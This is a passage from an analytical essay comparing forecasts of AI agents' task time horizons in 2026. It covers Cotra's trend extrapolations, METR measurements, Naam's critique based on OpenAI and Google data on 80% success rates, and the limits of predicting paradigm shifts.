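Trend-line forecasters extend a measured curve instead of defining stages. In January 2026, Cotra noted that time horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which would bring them to just under 20 hours by December. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours.

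By March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and she guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also doubted that the measure would still mean much at that length, because a project that takes months is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, while a one-hour bug fix can't usefully be split among several people. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage one another, they might handle projects of almost any size. What agents can do could then change abruptly even if the measured horizon rose smoothly.

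In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours, which is well within Cotra's first range and far below her revised guess. Even allowing for the change of tasks, this suggests that the simple extrapolation did at least as well as the correction she made after one impressive model.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of spending on compute. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, so the slowdown has not visibly started. The forecast is still a good example of how knowledge of stages could help, because someone who knows which method is driving growth can at least say what would change its pace, even if the trend alone doesn't show when that will happen.

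### What company data show

In November, Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both kinds of forecast greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for comparable models. For the best model available in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

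The choice of 80% makes a large difference. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some figures from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of those two bands gives rough horizons at both standards.

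| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, slower than METR's latest trend but still fast, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The curve is fitted to only two bands, and the 80% figures lie far outside them, but the October result is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more capable without becoming much more dependable on short tasks.

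Naam lists and answers three replies from his critics: Epoch AI's index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some real tasks may be impossible. The third could explain why the 80% figure persists. If a quarter of short requests can't be completed as written, or need a decision that only the researcher can make, no agent will reach 80%, however capable. By August, the AI Futures Project had stopped relying on time horizons alone, so Naam's criticism weakens AI 2027's original numbers more than the November forecast.

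He is right that a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean a company can leave an agent alone for a task of that length, since ordinary work is often messier and harder to check than METR's tasks. But OpenAI's agents improved quickly at the 50% standard, so his data don't show that progress has been slow.

### Levels that nobody has reached

All these forecasts assume that developers will keep improving their current methods or find new ones in time. Genewein and colleagues think it is possible to forecast to some extent how today's methods will evolve, because many researchers are openly working on them, but they call predicting the effects of true paradigm shifts "near impossible". They expect such shifts mainly when the current approach reaches its limit, and nobody knows where that limit is.

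If they are right, no one can confidently name the next level of a ladder of methods in advance. DARPA tried to do this with its third wave, and a larger second-wave system partly achieved what the third wave was supposed to deliver. A ladder of abilities can include a level that no system has reached, because "as good as top experts at virtually everything" makes sense whatever method is used. But a forecast of when that level will be reached is only as reliable as the assumption that existing methods will be enough.

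That makes dates for the nearest levels much more credible than dates for the highest. An Automated Coder may need only better versions of current agents, but superintelligence may need something no one has thought of. Even for an Automated Coder, Lifland's August forecast had a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. This wide range is more informative than the median because it shows how little the stages alone help predict when the next one will arrive.
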